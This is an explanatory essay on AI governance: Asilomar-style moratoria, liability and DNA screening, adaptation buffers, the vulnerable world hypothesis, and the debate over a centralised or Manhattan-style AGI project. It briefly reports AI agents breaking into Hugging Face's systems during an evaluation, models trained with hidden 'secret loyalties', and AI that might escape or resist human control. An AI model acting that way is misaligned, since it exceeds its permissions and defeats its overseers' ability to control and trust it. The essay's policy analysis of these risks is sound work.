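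About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. They included lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists. The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They also advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

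The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976 that set four levels of laboratory security. It began to relax them a few years later, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared.

Berg later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories had observed the moratorium. Vermeer attributes its success to the small number of researchers involved and to their focus on technical safety, on which they could agree. Researchers also waited only about seven months before the meeting at Asilomar, so they gave up little by complying.

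The guidelines that followed bound only institutions that took NIH money, and private companies could choose whether to comply. When Martin Cline of the University of California treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval, NIH could punish him by cutting his grants, but it had no such power over private companies. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to everyone and passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed such a law in 1977, covering private laboratories as well as Harvard and MIT.

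Asilomar's organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. The Soviet government was then building a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering, although it had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The ethical question arose again in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. His work had broken Chinese rules, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known of his plans but had not stopped him. This time leading scientists disagreed about whether to call for a moratorium.

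### Rules on use, liability and screening

A rule on use applies to what a person does with a technology, no matter who developed it. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the email. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a US Senate bill originally would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The law Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime, according to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan.

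Product standards apply to what companies sell. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses self-driving cars as an example. Companies with poor safety records fell behind Waymo, partly because regulators could take away a licence, as they did with Cruise. Clear rules can also speed adoption. The number of registered drones in the United States rose quickly after the aviation regulator set requirements for them in 2016. But a standard can be too broad. A law that labels all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk" covers software that reads scanned forms as well as software that rejects claims.

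Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to take care. It works best when a court can trace the harm to a product. That is fairly easy after a car crash and much harder with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products cause. Liability also works badly for very large harms, because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a company worth $10 billion stands to lose only $10 million on average, so it has far too little reason to spend on safety. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference, but not all of it.

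Screening at the point of sale relies on sellers to notice dangerous orders. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This is worth doing because a small Canadian team showed in 2017 that it could rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Biden's 2023 order on AI required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. Like the NIH guidelines, it didn't cover privately funded buyers, who could go elsewhere. Screening software also needs constant updating. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that existing software missed many of them, although an update caught most of the dangerous ones.

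Stronger defences help even when nobody knows who the attacker is. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling AI development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They want governments to also reduce the harm an AI capability does once it has spread, by helping people avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage.

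Software security is a somewhat encouraging example. For years, anyone has been able to download a fuzzer, a program that finds flaws in other programs by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers can find flaws on a scale no human can match, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Still, the early years of computer worms were painful, teenagers brought down major websites, and schools, hospitals and small government offices remain poorly protected.

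### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that it is unimportant. They expect its economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because companies and workers adapt slowly. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

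Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in "AI as Normal Technology" that governments have time to adapt and should build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their recommendations include better reporting of AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, because they think it would concentrate the market and could be defeated by one leaked model.

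The argument from slow adoption is weaker for misuse than for jobs, because a criminal can start using a new tool the same day, while a hospital needs years to change its procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their 2026 essay, and their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers. They also admit that resilience requires competent government. Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies would have to work together, which the United States has not done well. They think restricting a few AI companies appeals to politicians partly because it is easier.

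*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still differ from every earlier technology. But its policy conclusions are close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, since it holds that the West must not slow down its defences. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect most risks to come from deployment, after a system has proved itself in less important work. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, when no customer was using them, and slow adoption gives no protection against accidents of that kind.

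### Using the adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposes a way to combine delay with defence. She is responding to a plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that the danger is real but thinks such a plan cannot work indefinitely, because an ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less uranium every year, so that inspectors who started by watching a few enrichment plants would eventually have to watch anyone with enough soil.

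She calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer":

*buffer = date of wide availability − date when people can clearly see the ability coming*

A government can lengthen the time defenders have to prepare before a new ability spreads. Companies can delay releasing a new model's weights, so that the ability spreads later, and researchers can test models for warning signs, so that defenders can start earlier. Suppose tests give warning nine months before a new ability appears, and open-weight models match it three months after it appears. Defenders would have a year to prepare instead of three months.

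Whether that is enough depends on the defence. A software company can fix a known flaw in days, but replacing old control systems across a power grid takes years. Even Operation Warp Speed needed about seven months to get a vaccine authorised. Toner therefore suggests starting broad measures early, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

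She does not claim this will always succeed. Several new threats might arrive together, or someone might find a way to make existing open-weight models much better at hacking, in which case there would be almost no buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no experience with that problem.

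### Adoption and national power

Governments also want wide adoption. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends more on how well a country adopts general-purpose technologies than on who invents them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing through more of its economy and became the leading industrial power. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding attributes these differences in adoption largely to the supply of ordinary engineers and to links between universities and industry.

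On Ding's view, a government that wants to lead in AI should worry less about having the best model a few months early and more about training people to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Ding in support of policies that remove obstacles to adoption. But Ding relies on a few industrial revolutions that each took decades. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, or gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a short lead could matter before the slower gains from adoption arrive. Wider adoption also gives more people capable tools, so a country that follows Ding's advice has a greater need for the defences that Toner describes.

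### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some technologies might be too dangerous to spread at all. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, unless it changes how it governs itself. His main example is "easy nukes". Physicists in the 1930s did not know that a nuclear bomb would require rare materials and huge plants. Bostrom thinks cities could not have survived if anyone could have made one by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass.

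A rough formula shows what is at stake. If *n* people have a dangerous ability, each has a yearly chance *p* of trying to use it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about:

*1 − e^(−n·p·q)*

Suppose a million people could use a technology to carry out an attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year. If every attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one successful attack is 63 percent a year. Limiting access to 1,000 people would reduce that chance to 0.1 percent, while defences that stop 99 percent of attempts would reduce it to 1 percent even if all million people kept access. This calculation assumes that attackers act independently, but real attackers often copy each other.

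Nonproliferation reduces *n*, and Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly hope to reduce *q*. Bostrom argues that no defence may be good enough against some abilities, and that even a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack is unacceptable if it could kill millions. Governments would then have to prevent the technology's development or catch almost everyone who planned to use it. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device that films them continuously, and says an effective world authority might also be necessary. He does not recommend building this now, and he acknowledges such powers could lead to permanent tyranny.

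One reply is that controls might do more harm than the technology itself. Toner argues that controls on cheap AI would have to become ever more invasive and would still fail. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are personal judgements, because there are no similar past events to count. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. To prevent attacks with biological weapons, they would guard materials and equipment rather than restrict AI, since an attacker needs those as well as instructions.

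These replies are strong arguments against permanent surveillance as a policy for today's AI, but they do not show that every future AI ability will leave defenders a chance to stop an attack. The case for resilience depends on an attacker still having to do something difficult even with AI's help, and on someone being able to detect or prevent that step. Where tests suggest that neither condition holds, even a few months of restricted access would be valuable, and Toner supports delays of that kind.

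### One international body or several

Many of these measures need cooperation between countries. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, climate and other treaties to identify six considerations for deciding whether one international organisation should handle AI.

| Consideration | Likely effect of a single body | Example |
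|---|---|---|
| Political power | More influence over states and other organisations | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules |
| Cost of taking part | Less duplication, which helps poorer countries and charities | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements strain national delegations |
| Speed and flexibility | Slow to create and hard to reform | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to take effect |
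| Breadth against depth | Strict rules discourage states from joining | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join |
| Choice of forum | Fewer chances to move an issue elsewhere, for good or ill | Campaigners left a stalled forum and won a separate treaty against landmines |
| Coordination | Fewer conflicting rules, but less room to experiment | Separate trade agreements took decades to merge into one system |

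A single international body would have more political power and cost less than several separate ones, but it would act more slowly and have to trade off how many countries join against how much they commit to. Talks get slower as more countries join them. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on 38 percent. But separate bodies can work against each other for years. From 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of replacement chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and its members did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

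Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be useful, but a badly designed one would be worse than none because it would block better efforts. They expected governance to stay divided for the time being and recommended monitoring whether the separate bodies cooperated. Governance has stayed divided, with the Council of Europe opening an AI treaty for signature in 2024, the United Nations setting up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue in 2025, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, continuing its own work.

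The best arrangement probably depends on the measure. A limit on frontier training runs could start with a strict agreement between the United States and China, because few other countries could exceed the limit. Screening DNA orders requires nearly every country with a supplier to take part, because a buyer refused by one company can order from another abroad. A modest standard adopted by almost every country would therefore be better than a strict one adopted by only a few.

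## Should AI development be gathered into one project?

A government could change the number of frontier developers by merging the leading companies, taking control of their computers, or building its own laboratory, alone or with other countries. Supporters of a single project hope it would be easier to protect and to stop. Opponents doubt this, and many also fear the power it would have.

### Proposals for a national project

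In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme, though its plan was less like the Manhattan Project than that phrase suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Department would give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. The companies would remain private and could keep competing.

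Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast something closer to the original Manhattan Project in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to step in by 2027 or 2028, once officials saw that AI would decide military power and that start-ups could not keep their secrets from China. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and a computing cluster costing about a trillion dollars would be built at record speed. He thought the project's legal form mattered little, and that the companies might stay private and work under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

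One objection to this forecast is that armies also depend on electricity and steel, which governments mostly buy. They keep only the last steps of weapons development secret, such as the design of a bomber. If a trained model needs much more work before it has a military use, a government could guard that work and leave the model to a company. Aschenbrenner's forecast is more plausible if a model can do almost any military task as soon as its training ends.

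The US government might be able to centralise development without buying any company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential supplies. A president could use it to reserve so much computing power that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

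### International projects modelled on CERN

CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and its convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen invoked CERN in February 2025 when she announced €20 billion for large shared AI computing centres. Other proposals would have a joint institute concentrate on safety research. Neither the computing centres nor such an institute would reduce the number of frontier developers.

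Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in 2023 when they proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. The consortium would guard its models closely, so it could not publish everything as CERN does. It is more like the international authority that the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed for atomic energy in 1946, and it would also have to persuade rival powers to accept intrusive inspections. CERN's founders had an easier task, partly because no company was making money from particle physics.

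### The Genesis Mission

The US government has likened its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the two differ in their methods. President Trump created the mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI in a single platform to speed up scientific research. Darío Gil, the official in charge, said at an event described in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* that the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that he wants to double the results within a decade.

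Teams from laboratories, universities and companies apply to Genesis for money, and they typically keep the rights to their inventions while the government gets permission to use them. In its first year the programme received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, in fields from energy to health. AGI is not its goal, and it does not merge companies or limit the models they can build.

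The Genesis Mission's funding is small for a crash programme. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to their models. Even if the partners spent all of this in one year, the total would be about 0.02 percent of US GDP, compared with 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project at its peak. Amazon plans to invest almost 30 times that total in 2026.

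Both chambers of Congress also rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis across three offices. In late November 2026 lawmakers had not agreed on a final figure, and the department was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that lack of money was limiting the programme. He has also denied reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

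Critics have also attacked the terms of the partnership. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post argued that Washington owned the wartime project but would be a tenant of the technology companies in this one. A commentary from CAFE, a legal and political media company, objected that the order left the intellectual property rules until after the government had chosen its partners. These are reasonable complaints about an industrial policy, but they don't make Genesis a centralised AI project, because the companies continue their own frontier work outside it.

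### Public stakes and nationalisation

In 2026 American politicians began to discuss public ownership of AI companies. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that the shares would go into a fund that Sanders values at nearly $7 trillion. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block decisions that harm the public. The fund would pay out 5 percent a year, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American.

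TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill almost no chance of passing. It adds that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites with approval, holds at most 10 percent of any public company.

Trump has shown interest in much smaller stakes, which he described as almost "a partnership with the American public". His officials disagreed over whether to put the shares in investment accounts for children or in a sovereign wealth fund. By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, as Masnick (2026) recounts with some scorn in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*. Trump was still considering stakes in November, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

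In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and argues that the government should use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies outright, without paying their owners. The law is against this proposal, because the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Compensation would be very expensive, since Anthropic is reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, about 6 percent of US GDP.

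Italy's Five Star Movement has asked for "state-run" AI too. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) points out that this demand confuses public ownership with national control over data, which private European firms could also provide. It quotes Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, who suspects AI companies now welcome government involvement because it would relieve them of lawsuits and financial trouble.

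A public stake alone would not produce a single project. The government could own 5 percent of each rival and profit from their speed while they raced as hard as before. Sanders's bill is different because it covers half of the votes in every company, which would let the same commissioners press all of them to slow down together. No such plan is close to becoming law. Trump favours "self-policing", and the Democrats will have a new chance to regulate when they retake Congress in 2027 but will find it difficult, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

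### Racing

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful comparison of one project with several. It first considers how a single project would affect racing between developers, since those who fear losing may neglect safety.

Merging the Western projects would remove most of the competition between them. But the gain might be modest, because teams inside a large project can also race each other, and a government could use regulation to restrain separate companies.

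The effect on China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can afford to slow down later, so a merger that sped up American work could reduce racing. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling computers would put the largest American developer about a year ahead. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, so the American lead would grow to about 19 months. If China responded by pooling its own computers and also gained a year, the lead would return to seven months, with both countries moving faster.

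Hadshar and Davidson see several other ways the American lead could shrink. A merged project might be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even if the lead stayed long, American politicians might refuse to use it to pause development. It would be hard for them to announce a pause close to the end if they had created the project to beat China.

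### Safety effort

Hadshar and Davidson are most concerned about the period between AI that matches people and AI that far surpasses them. They expect safety research to be especially valuable then, and a developer without close rivals could spend longer on it.

Competition can also encourage safety. Companies examine each other's models for faults and publish safety research to look responsible, and they have a reason to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would lose these incentives. It would also rely more on its own staff to judge whether a model was safe, because fewer people elsewhere would have the expertise to contradict them.

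How much this matters depends on which dangers customers can see. A developer will lose business if its model deletes a client's files, but customers cannot easily tell whether a model would resist human control if it were much more capable. Competition therefore encourages developers to spend less on preventing dangers that customers cannot easily see, because that spending wins them little business.

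### Information security

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer security systems to defend, would have more money for each, and could call on government experts.

A simple calculation shows how the number of targets matters. If each of four companies has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its best model to a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

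*1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent*

A single project would be safer than the four together as long as its own chance stayed below 34 percent. That chance might be higher, since Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences are ready. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could offer more ways in than several small ones. The government could instead impose strict security rules on separate companies or help them meet those rules.

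They conclude that centralising development is more likely to keep models from terrorists and minor states than from China. Better defences would defeat weaker attackers, but China has the resources to keep trying and would have a stronger motive.

### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson's strongest objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company and no Western competitor with the skill to expose its misconduct. Companies now compete to offer the public better models at lower prices. Without that pressure, the project might keep its most capable models for itself and the government.

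A small group inside the project might use its AI systems to seize power. Hadshar and Davidson describe the possibility of "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. Rival developers would have the knowledge to detect this, but a merged project would leave fewer independent experts to look for it, and the president would already be closely involved.

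Congress could try to limit these dangers by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the project would have no competitor to lose customers to if it broke these rules, so they would work only if somebody was strong enough to enforce them.

They think centralising is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power, though they are very uncertain about this. They are more confident that nobody should be sure it would be good. The conclusion depends partly on how many companies there would otherwise be. If competition is going to leave one dominant developer anyway, a public project would concentrate power much less than their comparison implies.

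### The "Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, written soon after the commission made its recommendation, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman challenge the case for a national race more directly. They argue that anyone with good reason to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has equally good reason not to.

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but argue that it counts against racing. If China shared it, China would have a strong motive to attack before the Americans finished. A system powerful enough to defeat another great power would also be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it, and hurrying would make that more likely. If they kept control, the few officials in charge could use the system to overpower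 American democracy as easily as they could a foreign enemy.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The values below are invented to illustrate the difference and show how good each outcome is for the United States.

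| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 6 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States does better by holding back when:

*10p > 6p + 3(1 − p)*

That is true if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. If winning a one-sided race were worth 12 instead of 6, racing would be the better choice at every value of *p*, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how dangerous winning would be.

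An official can escape the trap by rejecting the shared premise that AI will give a decisive advantage. They might expect a large advantage that falls well short of decisive, as with better aircraft or computers, and so want to stay ahead without fearing a Chinese attack. But they would then have less need for a crash programme. Trust is also hard to establish when neither side can verify what the other is doing, as the Manhattan Project's one-sided race with Germany showed.

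### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage a national project before it succeeded. China could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and bomb the site if those failed. The three believe this threat already deters the great powers. In their view, a crash programme for superintelligence would invite these attacks and could not stay hidden, because satellites can easily see a data centre of the necessary size.

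Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that such deterrence requires developers to protect their models well enough to stop terrorists from stealing them, but still leave rival states able to watch and disrupt the work. A centralised project would upset this balance if it achieved the security its supporters want. China could no longer tell how close the project was to success, and might attack early as a precaution.

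The threat may also be less credible than Hendrycks and his colleagues think. A missile strike on an American data centre could start a nuclear war, and AI progresses gradually enough that no particular month would clearly be the last chance to strike. Cyberattacks are a more credible threat, but China could carry those out against private companies too.

Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and compare a national project with three alternatives. They rate the risks from their own analysis.

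| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries agree to halt frontier AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other by sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project does better than the present system only on misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt, though they admit it would be hard to arrange. Their ratings reflect their belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably escape human control. Readers who think this risk is small would rate both American scenarios better, though the danger of war would remain.

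### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development. She interviewed experts about how to make a government project less dangerous, and recommends seven features:

- Technical staff report dangerous abilities quickly, with protection for those who dissent.
- Agreed risk thresholds stop the work, and both staff and leaders can call an emergency pause.
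- A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, can refuse permission to train a new model.
- Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and plans for crises, such as the theft of a model.
- Engineers develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
- The board sets limits on how far AI systems may automate the project's own research.

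Reports would be due at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a set list, and whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown by a certain factor. Companies' own safety policies offer precedents. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI tested its models after every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold one. A hundredfold increase would therefore trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

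For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour. The atomic bomb project could have benefited from a similar system in 1941, when Briggs kept the MAUD report from his scientists.

Some of these measures would also help private companies. The board is the most important measure for a government project and the easiest to undermine. A president who wanted faster progress could pressure its members or ignore them, and secrecy would make it hard for Congress or the courts to find out. Hastings-Woodhouse's design would give well-meaning leaders timely warnings, but it does not fully answer Hadshar and Davidson's question of what would stop a very powerful project from discarding its restraints.

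### The case for centralising

The best argument for a single project is that somebody could stop it. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and must still pay its bills. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it. A government could halt its project for two years without going bankrupt. A single project would also give fewer people access to dangerous models, and RAND researchers have concluded that companies may be unable to protect their models from the most capable states without official help.

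Supporters can also reply that the present arrangement is hardly democratic. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of the AI companies with the US president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. Each company head can release a model that people might later misuse to harm millions, yet unlike the president, none of them is elected. Writing about the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an alleged Chinese spy, Higdon argues in *The CEO and the Spy* that private control of AI puts important military and intelligence matters beyond public oversight.

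This reply weakens the objection about concentrated power, but public ownership doesn't guarantee public control. Congress knew very little about the Manhattan Project, and Truman learned the details only after he became president. A government that isn't developing AI itself can also act as a check on several companies, but if it ran a merged project it would be both developer and regulator. Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that calls for central control recur when new information technologies appear, with safety and shared wealth among the usual justifications.

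Regulation could achieve much of what supporters want without a merger. Congress could give a public body the power to license frontier models and to halt development at all the companies at once, which is close to what the Common Dreams article recommends. That would deal with the commercial pressure against pausing and leave competitors in place to watch one another. Regulation would be harder to enforce than an order inside a single organisation, and the companies would lobby against it. A merger becomes more attractive if regulation fails, or if someone builds a model too dangerous for any private company to hold.

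### The dispute over the Manhattan comparison

American officials still invoke the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that the Manhattan comparison is among those that need closer examination. She accepts that the nuclear case is a useful warning about giving one person enormous responsibility. But she thinks the government most needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

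The historian Adam Tooze made a different criticism in a 2026 column for the Financial Times. He thinks the White House compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project because the story is urgent and tragic but also reassuring, with serious scientists facing moral dilemmas in a just war. He finds the nuclear arms race of the 1950s a closer match, since only the hydrogen bomb raised fears for human survival like those now common in Silicon Valley. The people in charge are also now business leaders with large conflicts of interest, so when they warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, the public suspects them of protecting their market.

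Tooze also notes that the Manhattan Project was a model of expert-led state industrial policy and opened an era of publicly funded university research, a system that the Trump administration and Elon Musk strongly oppose. Technology companies developed AI with private research budgets, which they funded at first from their own cash and now increasingly with money raised on Wall Street.

However, public funding would not remove private interests. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s prices, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to contractors, who worked to keep the government alarmed so that the spending would continue. The companies in a national AI project would have the same incentive.

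Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a national effort modelled on Apollo, which was civilian and largely public. They fear that a secret military project would destroy public trust and start an arms race that the United States might lose, because China is very good at building power stations and other large infrastructure. Their programme would fund safety research, energy, shared data and technical approaches that companies neglect, and help schools and small businesses adopt AI.

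Apollo is an odd model for AI, because the Moon landings soon ended, whereas Chessen and Martell want millions of people to keep using AI. Their plan is large, but it would do little to gather AI development into one project because it would spread public money across many developers and users.
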